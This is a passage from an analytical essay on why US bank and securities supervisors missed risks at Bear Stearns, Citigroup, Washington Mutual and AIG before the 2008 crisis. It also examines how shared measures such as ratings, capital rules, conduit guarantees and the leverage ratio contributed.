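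The division replied that the firm's stress tests were normal for the industry and that almost the entire banking sector had failed to foresee the scale of the housing decline. Cox wrote that no American bank's risk model before spring 2008 had included a mortgage collapse bad enough to bring down Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. This fairly answers the charge that SEC staff were unusually careless, but it also means they could not have found the omission by comparing one firm's tests with another's.

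In a November 2007 speech, *Remarks Before the AICPA/FMD National Conference on the Securities Industry*, Sirri (2007) said that very few people had known what super-senior CDOs were before that August. Some of his own staff had known, and their notes on the June meeting mention new companies that sold protection on super-senior tranches "at massive leverage levels". The staff asked who was buying the protection.

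### Blindness or inaction?

Supervisors can trust a measure so much that they miss a danger. They can also see the danger but do nothing because the firm meets the measure's standard. In that case, the measure acts like a legal safe harbor, a rule that protects anyone who meets a stated condition.

A simple model separates the two. A supervisor who cares about blame will act if:

*p* × *B* > *k*

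The supervisor acts if *pB* is greater than *k*, where *p* is the supervisor's estimate of the chance of disaster, *B* is the blame for having done nothing, and *k* is the burden of fighting the firm. Suppose *p* is 20%, *B* is 10 and *k* is 1. Then *pB* is 2, so the supervisor acts. A blindfold lowers *p*. If *p* falls to 5%, *pB* is 0.5 and the supervisor does nothing. A safe harbor leaves *p* at 20% but lowers *B*, because the supervisor can say later that the firm met the accepted standard. If *B* falls to 3, *pB* is 0.6 and the supervisor also does nothing.

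Supervisors are especially well protected from blame when they rely on a measure that other supervisors also use. If the measure fails, many others made the same mistake, but a supervisor who demands more than the common standard has to explain why this firm should hold more capital than its competitors. Pressing a firm for more capital was also difficult in those years. The auditors noted that before the crisis, a main worry about the American securities industry was that it was losing business to foreign markets, partly because its regulators might be requiring too much capital.

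Consistent with this description, the auditors concluded that the division "acted as though it did not believe it had a mandate" to make Bear Stearns raise capital while its capital ratio was above 10%. But under the Basel standards, supervisors were supposed to expect banks to stay above the minimum ratio and to step in early when a bank's particular risks called for more capital.

The division objected strongly, saying that 10% was only a reporting threshold and that it had always believed it could order a firm to raise capital or shrink. It also said it had told firms in the program to reduce outsized exposures in other areas, such as lending to particular foreign governments. If that is right, the division had the power to act on mortgages and did not use it.

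The division also called the report "fundamentally flawed" and said that the auditors had not interviewed the division's senior management or anyone at Bear Stearns about critical points. It said that Kyle had spent only three hours with the division's staff before writing. The auditors answered that they had spoken with the division's management every week, and sometimes every day, for five months, and that the division had ignored two sets of written questions. The division still accepted 20 of the 23 recommendations addressed to it, including those on capital, concentration and leverage. The three it rejected concerned firms' communication plans, old inspection findings and the approval of firms before their inspections were complete.

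The staff knew enough about the growing mortgage holdings and the weak models to demand changes, so their failure there was mainly inaction. They seem not to have foreseen that the market would freeze or that lenders would refuse even secured loans, but neither did most of the industry. The safe harbor explanation is inferred from what the division did, and some of the staff may simply have overestimated how much the firm's hedges and profits reduced the danger.

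Cox (2008) gave a different explanation in *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program*, saying that "voluntary regulation does not work", because firms could leave the program when they liked, which weakened the SEC's mandate. In comments attached to the audit, Cox added that the SEC had copied its measures of capital and liquidity from commercial banking, "with unfortunate results".

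Because supervision was voluntary, the staff were probably more timid. But the SEC could still put pressure on firms, since one that left would have lost its favorable capital treatment and might have faced restrictions in Europe. After Bear Stearns collapsed, the division, without any new law, required the remaining firms to hold more liquid assets.

Supervisors with firmer legal powers than the SEC were not obviously bolder. GAO told Congress in March 2009 that regulators had found many weaknesses in the stress tests of several large institutions before the crisis. In its limited review, GAO found no case in which regulators had taken aggressive steps because of those weaknesses. In some cases they had held back because the institutions looked financially strong and their managers had promised to improve.

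## Did having several supervisors help?

Bear Stearns had only one group supervisor, so its collapse is weak evidence about whether a second would have helped. Citigroup, Washington Mutual and AIG each had at least two. In all three cases, at least one examiner had recorded a worry by early 2006, more than a year before the mortgage market broke down, but these worries led to little change.

### Citigroup

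The OCC said a legal barrier kept it from knowing what lay behind Citibank's liquidity puts, which were the bank's promises to fund CDOs run from New York. Citibank's London branch is a better test because it was part of the bank, and the OCC could examine it freely.

In October and November 2005 the Fed led a two-week review of structured credit in London, and OCC staff took part. The Citibank desk under review traded correlation, meaning its profits depended on how likely borrowers were to default together. Vourvoulias (2005), in *Citibank London Correlation Book*, judged the desk's price risk high and warned that model errors or changes in market liquidity or pricing methods could badly hurt its results. That year the OCC strongly criticized Citibank's oversight of its riskier credit derivatives. The bank cut back trading and replaced the managers.

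So joint supervision could work. But in 2006 and early 2007 the London desk turned to synthetic CDOs, which use derivatives to copy the risk of mortgage securities instead of holding the securities themselves. The desk reportedly expanded after Citigroup capped its New York CDO business. It sold the lower layers to clients and kept the super-senior ones, about $6 billion in the bank and more in a London affiliate. OCC examiners returned in the first quarter of 2007 and again judged the risk to be high, but by then the exposure was already considerable. Just before the examiners sent their letter, Citibank gave the desk a new manager whom the examiners trusted.

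The OCC also admitted that the exposures Citigroup reported in late 2007 were much larger than those OCC examiners had seen in the bank's risk reports earlier that year. Barnes (2010), in testimony to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, explained that Citigroup valued its super-senior tranches by comparing them with other AAA tranches that had recently sold. Citigroup therefore generally kept them on its books at full price until the end of June 2007, so a second supervisor reading the same books would have learned nothing more than the first.

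Citigroup's totals also depended on what it chose to count. A 2007 risk management presentation, listed in the St. Louis Fed's archive of the Commission's documents, showed $13 billion of subprime exposure in the trading and investment banking business. It listed another $16 billion of super-senior tranches and $27 billion of puts separately, so the first figure was less than a quarter of the total.

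The Fed was better placed than the OCC to add up such figures because it supervised the parent company and several affiliates. One of these affiliates held about 80% of Citigroup's leveraged loans, which are loans to companies that already have a lot of debt. Citigroup raised its limit on loans waiting for buyers from $35 billion to $50 billion in 2006, and to $100 billion six months later. When buyers disappeared in mid-2007, the affiliate had too little capital and cash to keep the loans, so Citigroup put them on Citibank's books. As with the puts, the bank took on risk that had built up outside the OCC's supervision, but this time credit ratings on mortgage securities played no part.

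In 2005, the Fed's own reviewers found that its New York staff had too few resources for consistent, continuous supervision. In 2009, they called the program for Citigroup "less-than-effective", though they thought the team was well qualified. A broader internal review by the Federal Reserve (2009) found that examiners of the largest firms usually updated their grades once a year, and sometimes left them unchanged while a firm was visibly getting worse. In some cases, the reviewers could not tell whether New York staff had checked the quality of the work they relied on from other supervisors.

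The 2009 findings are imperfect evidence about the years before the crisis, because the New York Fed had moved many examiners to emergency work in 2008 and 2009. But reviewers had also found slow supervision in 2005, when there was no emergency.

There is also some evidence that a new supervisor could notice what earlier ones had missed. In October 2006 Citigroup moved about $200 billion of assets into Citibank from other parts of the group. Roughly a tenth were subprime mortgages, made by units that the Fed, the states and OTS had supervised. The OCC found the mortgages substantially worse than expected and ordered the bank to increase its reserves against losses. The OCC has an interest in telling this story. It found the problem without needing a new risk measure, by looking at the loans, most of which Citigroup had already made.

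In its account, the OCC mentions no dispute with the Fed over super-senior tranches before August 2007. Both agencies seem to have thought the tranches were safe. In a February 2008 letter, the OCC (2008) described two examinations, one of Citigroup's governance and one of how it valued the CDO positions and puts it had disclosed the previous November. According to CJR's *Bloomberg Reveals Citi's Deceptive Reporting* (2011), the OCC concluded that risk managers had "insufficient authority" and that the board had no effective oversight role. The examiners were evidently able to criticize the bank severely, but they did so after the losses.

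### Washington Mutual

Washington Mutual, with more than $300 billion in assets, had OTS as its main supervisor and the FDIC as backup. The most detailed account of their work is *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010), by the Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General.

Most of Washington Mutual's losses came from loans it owned directly, so credit ratings were not the main problem. In 2005 the bank decided to make more high-risk loans, which it expected to be far more profitable. It estimated that it would earn $3,000 from selling a $200,000 subprime loan, compared with $380 for an ordinary fixed-rate loan.

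By the end of 2007 Washington Mutual also held about $59 billion of "option" mortgages, which let borrowers pay less than the interest they owed and added the unpaid interest to their debt. The debt was growing in this way on 84% of these mortgages by value. The bank had let borrowers state their income without proving it on 73% of them. Examiners could find such weaknesses in the loan files.

OTS's examiners found the problems at Washington Mutual. They spent 17,825 hours on the 2003 examination and more than 31,000 on the one that began in September 2007. Between 2003 and 2008 they recorded 545 findings and repeatedly criticized the thrift's lending standards. Yet OTS kept the thrift's overall CAMELS grade at 2, "fundamentally sound", until February 2008. It relied largely on Washington Mutual's own system to track whether the thrift had fixed the problems.

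The FDIC rated large institutions on a separate scale, from A (low concern) to E (serious concern). The ratings were meant to measure the risk to the deposit insurance fund, and they reflected factors such as the firm's product mix and strategy.

| Date | FDIC's own risk grade | OTS's CAMELS grade | Category for insurance premiums |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2003 | B | 2 | lowest risk |
| July 2004 | B/C | 2 | lowest risk |
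| June 2007 | C | 2 | lowest risk |
| March 2008 | D | 3 | second-lowest risk |
| June 2008 | E | 3 | second-lowest risk |

This is the best evidence from the three firms that a second supervisor can reach a different judgment. The FDIC's grade worsened almost four years before OTS's did. In its report for the second quarter of 2005, the FDIC warned that subprime lending, weak underwriting and the concentration of loans in a few places made the portfolio riskier than the usual measures suggested.

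But the difference was smaller than it looks in the table. The FDIC lowered its grade in 2004 because of flat earnings and pressure to cut costs, not because of risky loans, and then left it unchanged for three years. Until 2008 it also agreed that a CAMELS grade of 2 was right. Borrowers were still paying, and Washington Mutual was still profitable. Both agencies relied on the loans' recent performance, which was of little use in predicting what would happen when house prices fell.

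A real dispute finally arose when the FDIC began using a different kind of measure. In 2007, after the mortgage lender Countrywide nearly collapsed, the FDIC's chairman asked for a model that estimated how much capital a bank would need to cover future losses. By May 2008 the FDIC was using the model to argue that Washington Mutual needed another $5 billion in capital and deserved a grade of 4, while OTS wanted to give the bank a 3.

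The argument went on through the summer. On September 8 the head of supervision at the FDIC wrote to OTS's chief operating officer, who replied that the regional offices should finish their own discussions first. Two days later the FDIC told Washington Mutual's new chief executive that it intended to assign a 4. OTS agreed to the 4 on September 18. By then customers were withdrawing their money, and they took out a net $16.7 billion in the eight days after Lehman Brothers collapsed. OTS closed the thrift on September 25.

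The FDIC's interests, as well as its model, may have contributed to its stricter view. Its former chairman William Isaac pointed out at the time that an insurer wants to deal with a weak bank early, while the bank is still worth something to a buyer, but the main supervisor wants to keep the bank alive. That is a decent argument for having both, because a supervisor with a different reason to worry may ask for different evidence.

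The inspectors general thought it speculative to say that tougher action would have saved Washington Mutual, but they thought formal enforcement in 2006 or 2007 might have pushed its managers to reduce the losses. The thrift counted as "well capitalized" on the day it closed, so the legal triggers for automatic intervention never applied. The FDIC had estimated that liquidating it would cost about $41.5 billion, enough to empty the insurance fund, but JPMorgan Chase bought it without any loss to the fund.

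### AIG

AIG was mainly an insurer, with about $1 trillion in assets. State regulators supervised its American insurance companies. OTS supervised the whole group because AIG owned a thrift, which had $1.1 billion in assets, about a thousandth of the group's total.

AIG Financial Products, the unit that did the most damage, sold credit default swaps under which it would pay if losses on a pool of debt exceeded a set amount. By March 2007 its super-senior swaps covered $467.4 billion of debt, up from $360.9 billion a year earlier. Some of these swaps covered the super-senior layers of CDOs that contained subprime loans, though most of the debt was not mortgage debt.

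The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) examined the unit between April and July 2007, and its *Targeted Review* (2007) described the risk of these swaps as "low". The unit's main systems for market risk and credit risk both put that risk at zero because they treated a loss as almost impossible. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, AIG therefore used an additional model designed by Gary Gorton, a Yale finance professor.

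The model simulated losses on each pool of debt under very bad conditions. AIG then set the loss level above which it would have to pay so that simulated losses stayed below that level in 99.85% of runs, or all but 15 in 10,000. To represent bad conditions, the model used the worst available "rating transition matrices", tables of how often debt with one rating later moves to another or defaults. The model could also include downgrades and lower recoveries after defaults. OTS took comfort that AIG's test was stricter than the rating agencies' own.

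The comparison with the agencies was a weak check because AIG's model started from their ratings. If the agencies had underestimated how strongly mortgage securities would fail together, using a harsher version of the same history might not correct the error. Michael Finn, an OTS regional director, said in *Statement of Michael E. Finn* (2010) that the rating agencies and AIG's auditor had also accepted the model's assumptions. Approval from four parties was weaker support than it seemed because they trusted much the same evidence.

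The model also left out the risk that AIG would have to post cash collateral when the market price of a CDO or AIG's own credit rating fell. Better default forecasts would not have fixed this, because AIG could owe collateral even if every borrower was still paying. For example, if a $100 million tranche fell to $80 million and the contract required AIG to cover the whole fall, AIG would have to provide $20 million in cash.

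AIG had about $80 billion of obligations and commitments by December 2005, when it decided to stop selling swaps on CDOs with subprime loans. On the same terms, a 20% fall in prices would have required $16 billion in cash. The Congressional Oversight Panel (2010), which Congress had set up to monitor the bailouts, concluded that AIG's model was not robust enough to predict the effect of large price falls.

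OTS's 2007 review did not fill this gap either. It left out the unit's capital and did not focus on its accounting or treasury work, where an examiner might have asked about collateral. OTS planned to cover some of these matters in a separate examination of the parent. The examiners warned that CDOs with subprime loans might perform worse than similarly rated securities had in the past, but they put off a detailed review of that exposure until 2008. Consumer Watchdog reported that Scott Polakoff, a senior OTS official, later admitted that the agency had not fully assessed how vulnerable the swaps were to falling prices or rating downgrades. He thought OTS should have taken an entirely different approach in 2004.

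Meanwhile, AIG's insurance companies were adding to the same danger under other supervisors. They lent out securities for cash, most of which they had to repay or renew about every two weeks. AIG put much of this cash into AAA-rated mortgage securities that would take years to pay off, rather than the safe, short-term investments that securities lenders usually choose. At its largest, the lending program had $90 billion in assets. By the end of September 2008, mortgage securities worth about $40 billion on paper had a market value of $23.5 billion.

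Investors in AAA mortgage securities eventually lost little on average, so the ratings on these bonds may not have been badly wrong about defaults. Low eventual losses did not help AIG, which needed to sell the bonds or borrow against them right away. If mortgage prices fell by 20%, the swaps could require $16 billion from AIG, and its $40 billion of bonds would be worth $8 billion less. The swaps were in a unit that state regulators did not supervise, and the bonds were in companies for which OTS relied on the states, so a supervisor had to add figures from both to see the $24 billion problem.

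OTS did become more critical of AIG. In March 2006 it told AIG's board about weaknesses in AIG Financial Products' stress tests and risk controls. In March 2008 it lowered its grade for the whole group, six months before the rating agencies' downgrade set off the final demands for cash. So by then OTS was not simply following the agencies. Finn does not mention any order requiring the parent company to raise cash or cut its exposure after OTS lowered the grade.

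The clearest disagreement came in August 2008, between OTS and the New York Fed, which did not supervise AIG. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, OTS was confident that AIG could raise money in the markets if it needed to, but the New York Fed was not. Kevin Coffey, an analyst at the New York Fed, wrote that AIG was under growing pressure for both capital and cash, pointing to the losses on the lending program's investments and the demands for collateral on the swaps. He had put the two problems together, but the positions were already years old, and a month later the Fed had to lend AIG $85 billion.

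### Power, fees and deference

The agencies often blamed a lack of legal power, sometimes fairly. The OCC could not freely examine Citibank's sister companies, and in 2000 Congress had stopped the states from regulating AIG's swaps. To take enforcement action against Washington Mutual, the FDIC normally had to make a written request to OTS, wait 60 days and then ask its own board, which included the director of OTS. In an emergency it could skip the request but still needed the board's agreement. FDIC officials briefly considered this and decided it would be easier to persuade OTS to lower the bank's grade.

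Complaints about limited legal authority are less convincing. OTS told the Congressional Oversight Panel that AIG's swaps were outside its authority. The Panel answered that OTS had both the power and the duty to make AIG reduce its risk. Finn's narrower explanation was that the law on thrift holding companies existed mainly to protect the thrift. Even so, OTS had examined the swaps unit several times and made recommendations to AIG's board. OTS had all the power it needed at Washington Mutual, and the OCC faced no legal barrier at Citibank's London branch. Legal limits made the failures worse but cannot explain all three.

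OTS may have been more lenient because it depended on fees from the firms it supervised. Washington Mutual alone provided 12% to 15% of those fees, or $32 million to $40 million in 2008. A large thrift could threaten to change its charter and take its fees elsewhere. American Banker's *Wamu Policing Slammed; Levin Blames OTS Execs* reports that Senator Carl Levin accused OTS of treating its relationship with Washington Mutual as "collaborative". The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report listed AIG's success in selecting a weak regulator among the reasons the company failed, according to Insurance Journal's *What the Financial Crisis Commission Concluded About AIG’s Failure* (2011).

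The fees plausibly explain why OTS was reluctant to punish Washington Mutual, but they are a poor explanation for the grade of 2. The FDIC did not depend on the thrift's examination fees and would have had to pay for its failure, yet it accepted the same grade until 2008. OTS also spent increasing hours on the thrift and kept recording its problems. An agency that wanted only to please a client would probably have examined it less closely.

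Deference did more to weaken the FDIC, the second supervisor at Washington Mutual. Under a 2002 agreement among the bank agencies, the FDIC had to rely as far as possible on the work of the main supervisor, OTS. To send in extra examiners, the FDIC had to show that a bank was at heightened risk, which usually meant a CAMELS grade of 3 or worse, or that its condition was deteriorating. The inspectors general called this circular, because the FDIC needed access to the bank to assess its risk. OTS decided whether the FDIC had met the test and also assigned the CAMELS grade.

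In September 2006 OTS refused the FDIC's request to take part in an examination, partly because the FDIC had not disagreed with its earlier findings. OTS relented two months later but let the FDIC's full-time examiner work at the thrift only while OTS's team was there. In 2007 OTS refused to let FDIC staff read the home loan files, which the FDIC wanted to see because it suspected that OTS had not studied them well enough.

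The agreement had a reasonable purpose, which was to spare banks from answering the same questions twice. A second examination takes up a bank's time whether or not it finds anything, and it helps only on the few occasions when the first examiner is wrong. But a rule that allows a second examination only after the first examiner has found trouble gives up most of that benefit to save the time.

The FDIC also could not use its own A-to-E grade to set a thrift's insurance premium category. It had to use OTS's grade and the thrift's capital level. Washington Mutual therefore paid no premiums from 2003 to 2006. From 2007, the premium for large banks in the lowest-risk category also depended partly on the credit ratings of their debt. The FDIC considered a small increase in the third quarter of 2007 but decided against it, partly because recent rating downgrades would soon raise the premium automatically.

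Supervisors could also fail to share what they knew. According to a later official review of JPMorgan Chase, quoted by beSpacific, the New York Fed had identified risks in the bank's Chief Investment Office and planned examinations in 2008 and 2010. It did not discuss those risks with the OCC, although its own guidance required it to.

### How much could another supervisor add?

Extra supervisors add less protection when they all rely on the same evidence, even if they are diligent and have all the power they need. If four supervisors each miss a danger 30% of the time, and their errors are independent, all four will miss it only 0.8% of the time.

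If they also share a measure that hides the danger from all of them 10% of the time, and their mistakes stay unrelated when it works, the formula for a common-cause failure gives:

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.3⁴ = 10.7%

A fifth supervisor lowers this only to 10.2%. It helps much more to give one of the original four a different source of evidence. If that supervisor still misses the danger 30% of the time, whether or not the shared measure fails, the chance becomes:

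0.10 × 0.3 + 0.90 × 0.3⁴ = 3.7%

These numbers are invented, and real supervisors are probably less independent than the calculation assumes, because they read the same newspapers and live through the same housing boom. At Washington Mutual, the FDIC had its own scale and its own examiner but still gave great weight to the fact that borrowers were making their payments.

The calculation also counts a danger as caught once somebody notices it, but supervisors of these firms often noticed something and then did too little. Suppose each of the four supervisors who notices the danger acts on it only some of the time, independently of the others, and that action by any one of them is enough. The table gives the chance that nobody acts.

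| How often a supervisor who notices acts | With the shared measure | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| always | 10.7% | 0.8% |
| three times in four | 15% | 5% |
| one time in four | 52% | 46% |

The shared measure causes most of the failures if supervisors nearly always act on what they see, but removing it barely helps if they rarely act. Washington Mutual is closer to the second case, since its examiners had written down hundreds of problems. At Citigroup and AIG, supervisors saw some warning signs but also trusted figures that understated the danger, so they needed both better evidence and more willingness to act on it.

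## How much of the damage came from shared measures?

If a capital rule understates the risk of an asset, all the supervisors who trust the rule will miss the same risk. The rule may also lead banks to buy the asset, because they can hold it with little capital, and the banks then share the same exposure. These problems are easy to confuse, but either can happen without the other.

Suppose ten banks are subject to a rule that badly understates the risk of a certain bond. If only one bank buys the bond heavily, no supervisor stops it, and it fails. If all ten do, they fail together, leaving no healthy bank to buy their assets or lend to their customers. Banks can also buy heavily into the same bonds when no rule encourages it, and a supervisor with its own measure of risk might then notice.

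### The case against uniform rules

In *The Worst Regulation in History*, Friedman and Kraus argue that the 2001 joint rule on securitization tranches may be more responsible for the crisis than any other factor. By their figures, American banks bought almost 25% of all subprime mortgage securities in the five years after the rule took effect. Banks came to hold about three times as much securitized mortgage debt, relative to their size, as other investors.

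Jeffrey Friedman and Wladimir Kraus argue that a regulator's mistake does more damage than an investor's because it pushes a whole industry the wrong way instead of losing one fortune. They don't think the regulators were foolish. AAA mortgage securities looked safe to almost everyone in 2001, and Friedman and Kraus doubt that anyone could have written a better rule with the knowledge of the time. Their book, *Engineering the Financial Crisis*, makes a similar case against the Basel capital standards.

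The law professor Roberta Romano applies the argument to international regulation. Romano (2019) points out in *Pitfalls of Global Harmonization of Systemic Risk Regulation* that a bank with $40 of capital could hold a $1,000 mortgage or $2,500 of highly rated mortgage securities. Banks held more of these securities on average than insurers, pension funds or hedge funds. Romano infers that investors who did not get this capital saving did not find the securities especially attractive. In an earlier article, *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions*, she proposed letting countries depart from the Basel standards if other countries reviewed the plan first.

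American insurance regulators also relied on ratings. An insurer needed $0.3 million of capital for $100 million of AAA bonds, whether a manufacturer or a mortgage pool backed them. A bank needed $8 million for the manufacturer's bonds and $1.6 million for the mortgage securities. The difference between the two bank charges, more than the use of ratings itself, gave banks a special reason to buy mortgage securities.

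Friedman and Kraus still attribute too much to a single rule. The rule did not apply to Bear Stearns or Lehman Brothers at the group level, though both later calculated their capital under similar Basel standards. They say that Basel II extended the rule's approach to foreign banks in 2004, but Basel II was only agreed that year, and some European banks were still using the old standards when the crisis began.

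Gerding (2009), in *Code, Crash, and Open Source*, argues that regulators had outsourced much of their work to the financial industry's own risk models, which became a "new financial code" that outsiders could not inspect. The models failed partly because of design flaws and partly because the people who ran them had interests of their own. This argument applies even if banks own different assets.

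A third version concerns selling. Before the crisis, the economists Jon Danielsson, Hyun Song Shin and Avinash Persaud warned that firms with similar risk models would all try to sell at the same time. Suppose a bank limits its one-day VaR to $100 million. Using the same 2.33 multiple as before, the largest position it can hold is:

position = $100 million ÷ (2.33 × daily volatility)

At a volatility of 1%, the limit allows $4.3 billion of bonds. If volatility doubles, the limit allows only about $2.1 billion, so the bank has to sell half. One bank can do this without much trouble. If twenty banks have the same limit and the same bonds, together they have to sell $43 billion. Those sales lower prices and raise volatility again, which forces more sales.

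Romano thinks VaR limits forced banks to sell assets in 2007 and 2008, but O'Brien and Szerszen doubted that VaR had risen fast enough to do so. A VaR limit also could not have forced UBS to sell its super-senior tranches, because they had added little to its VaR.

Banks might also have become similar without regulation. Goodhart and Wagner (2012), in *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system*, warn that large banks now operate in the same markets and do similar things. According to *Appreciating diversity*, they expect this even without regulation because a government is more likely to rescue banks that fail together, and because no single bank bears the extra risk that its similarity creates for others. Romano accepts that banks may herd anyway, but thinks low capital charges determined which assets they herded into.

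### The same rule, very different holdings

The typical bank owned few highly rated tranches, which suggests that the 2001 rule did not give banks a common portfolio. *Why Did Holdings of Highly Rated Securitization Tranches Differ So Much* (Erel, Nadauld and Stulz, 2012) estimates the holdings of 231 publicly traded American bank holding companies at the end of 2006. The median company had 0.15% of its assets in private tranches rated A or better, so even a total loss on them would have done it little damage.

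The averages for larger banks were much higher. The last column below adds assets in conduits, which were separate companies that banks used to buy assets with borrowed money. That column is an upper estimate because conduits also held other assets.

| Bank or group | Highly rated tranches, share of assets | With conduits |
|---|---|---|
| All 231, average | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| 14 banks with large trading books, average | 5.0% | 6.6% |
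| Citigroup | 5.8% | 10.7% |
| Bank of America | 2.0% | 5.1% |
| JPMorgan Chase | 1.1% | 4.3% |

Citigroup's holdings came to about $201 billion, or 10.7% of its assets. Its common equity was 6.3% of its assets, so a 60% loss on these holdings would have wiped out that equity. JPMorgan had the same federal bank supervisors and capital rules, but its holdings, excluding those in its conduits, were about a fifth as large relative to its size.

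Erel and colleagues found that the best predictor of whether a bank bought heavily into highly rated tranches was whether it securitized loans itself. The 49 companies that did so held about 1.5 percentage points more of their assets in these tranches, after adjusting for size and other differences. These banks kept an inventory for trading, knew the product, and could reassure customers by owning some of it.

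These tests gave little support to capital rules as an explanation. Banks whose leverage had risen most around the introduction of the 2001 rule did not hold significantly more of the tranches in 2006. Banks that could use VaR for their trading books did not hold significantly more either, after controlling for size. The tests also gave little support to bad pay incentives or weak risk management departments as explanations, although the data on risk management covered only 61 banks.

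These results are evidence against the idea that the rule pushed every bank into mortgage securities. But a comparison between banks can't measure the effect of a rule that applied to all of them. If a government halves the tax on trucks, haulage companies will buy far more trucks than dentists will. A researcher who compares the two groups will attribute the difference to their type of business, even if the tax cut caused most of the purchases.

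Changes over time are more helpful, though the evidence from them is mixed. The Mercatus Center's *The Recourse Rule, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Financial Crisis* summarizes a study by Stephen Miller, who compared banks' holdings before and after the 2001 rule. At the largest securitizing banks, holdings of highly rated tranches rose from 0.24 times core capital at the end of 2001 to 1.04 times in the third quarter of 2007. At the smallest banks, the ratio never exceeded 0.14.

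The increase looks much smaller as a share of total assets. Erel and colleagues found that this share rose from 2.1% in early 2002 to 3.3% in early 2007 at securitizing banks, a change that could be due to chance, and that it hardly changed at other banks. Miller's findings fit the view that the rule encouraged the largest banks but, as stated in the summary, do not establish that it caused the crisis.

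One reason most banks passed up the low capital charge on private mortgage securities is that they already had a security with the same 20% risk weight. Banks of every size held far more mortgage securities backed by government-sponsored companies such as Fannie Mae than private ones. Switching to private tranches would have earned a little more interest but saved no capital.

The gain was also too small to interest a small bank. If a bank with $2 billion of assets put 5% of them into AAA tranches and earned 0.1 percentage points after borrowing costs, it would make $100,000 a year. That might not pay for the analyst it would need to choose the tranches. Many banks also held more capital than the rules required, so a lower requirement was worth little to them.

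Only a few large banks therefore held the common portfolio, and even their holdings differed a good deal. But the three largest banks in the sample held half of its total assets, so the financial system could get into serious trouble even if the other 228 didn't make the same mistake.

### Conduits and the missing capital

Conduits provide better evidence that capital rules changed banks' behavior. In *Securitization without risk transfer*, Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013) counted 301 conduits that had $1.24 trillion of commercial paper outstanding at the start of 2007.

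The sponsoring bank usually promised to repay the investors if the conduit could not sell new paper. American regulators distinguished two kinds of guarantee. A credit guarantee covered losses on the assets, so the bank needed as much capital as if it owned them. A liquidity guarantee was supposed to cover only the risk that investors would stop buying the paper. The bank did not have to pay if the assets were already in default, and for years it needed no capital for this guarantee.

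Banks defined default so that it came too late to affect investors. For rated assets, default usually meant a downgrade below investment grade. The commercial paper typically came due within a month, so investors could get out long before such a downgrade. Banks therefore took on nearly all the risk of the assets without the capital charge.

In July 2004 the four bank agencies set the capital requirement for liquidity guarantees to conduits at a tenth of the requirement for loans held by the bank itself. For $100 million of ordinary business loans, a bank needed $8 million of capital if it held them itself and $800,000 if it put them in a conduit with a liquidity guarantee. Paper issued by commercial banks' conduits with such guarantees grew from $500 billion in September 2004 to $900 billion in July 2007.

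The growth could have had other causes, so Acharya and colleagues compared 126 large American and European banks from 2000 to 2006. Again, most had no exposure. Banks with less equity relative to their assets tended to sponsor more paper with liquidity guarantees. When the ratio of equity to assets was one standard deviation higher, a bank's exposure to such paper was lower by 10.4% of its equity. The average exposure was 25.2% of equity.

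Two comparisons provide strong evidence that the capital saving mattered. Banks short of equity did not sponsor more paper with credit guarantees, which exposed them to much the same losses but saved no capital. If they had simply wanted more risk, they would probably have sponsored more of this paper too. Spain and Portugal required full capital for both kinds of guarantee, and their banks sponsored no conduits.

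Investors were mostly safe when the market seized up in August 2007. Only 2.5% of the commercial paper had defaulted by the end of 2008, and none of that had a liquidity guarantee. The banks took the losses, which Acharya and colleagues estimated at $68 billion to $204 billion, assuming the assets lost 5% to 15% of their value.

All four bank agencies made this mistake together, but reliance on a bad measure only partly explains it. Ratings contributed, since most conduits could buy only AAA assets or unrated ones of similar quality, and money market funds could buy the paper because it had a top rating. VaR contributed little. The agencies had distinguished between two promises that were nearly the same, and a perfectly accurate rating would not have corrected that.

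All ten of the largest conduits belonged to European banks, so the American agencies aren't to blame for the whole market. Romano's international argument fits this market better than Friedman and Kraus's, because most European countries had similar loopholes.

### Was the leverage ratio a better measure?

American supervisors had one capital measure, the leverage ratio, that used neither ratings nor models, so a generous rating on a CDO could not improve a bank's ratio.

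During the Basel II talks, large banks complained that the leverage ratio would interfere with the new, more precise requirements. When the American agencies tested the new formulas on 26 institutions, the minimum capital requirement fell by 15.5% overall and by at least 26% at half of them. FDIC officials saw this as a reason to keep the leverage ratio. In October 2006 the agency's new chairman, Sheila Bair, told an international conference of bank supervisors in Mexico that the Basel Committee should consider a leverage ratio for all countries.

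The FDIC had to pay if a bank failed, so it had reason to be wary of formulas that produced such large reductions. The American agencies kept the leverage ratio, but most European countries still had none when the crisis began. Figures from Acharya and colleagues for conduit sponsors at the start of 2007 show the effect. The last column is calculated from their figures for core capital and total assets.

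| Bank | Core capital, share of risk-weighted assets | Core capital, share of total assets |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | 8.7% | 6.0% |
| Citigroup | 8.6% | 4.8% |
| HBOS (Britain) | 8.1% | 3.8% |
| ABN Amro (Netherlands) | 8.5% | 2.4% |
| Deutsche Bank (Germany) | 8.5% | 1.5% |

The five banks had almost identical risk-weighted capital ratios, even though JPMorgan had four times as much capital relative to its total assets as Deutsche Bank. European accounting exaggerates this gap because it counts derivatives more fully in total assets.

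Still, the figures in the second column are a poor guide to which banks needed government rescues, although five banks are far too few for a fair test. Citigroup and HBOS needed rescues, while Deutsche Bank, which had the lowest figure, took no capital from the German state.

Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England made the best-known case for the simpler measure, the leverage ratio, at a conference in Jackson Hole. *The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012) examined about 100 of the world's largest banks as they stood in 2006. It found that the leverage ratio helped to predict which of them would fail and the risk-weighted ratio did not. A dog can catch a frisbee without solving the equations for its flight, and Haldane and Madouros argued that a simple rule may also work better for supervisors, because banking crises are rare and a complicated formula needs a lot of data to get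 its many estimates right.

Later work gives the leverage ratio qualified support. *Predicting bank failures*, by Yang, examines 417 bank failures between 2008 and 2012. It finds that the leverage ratio predicted failure better than the risk-weighted capital ratio at large banks, but that both ratios were important at smaller ones. That makes sense, since small banks with ordinary loans had fewer ways to lower their risk weights than large banks with models and securitizations. Acharya and colleagues cite an earlier study of failures in the early 1990s, before these techniques spread, which found that the two ratios predicted failure about equally well.

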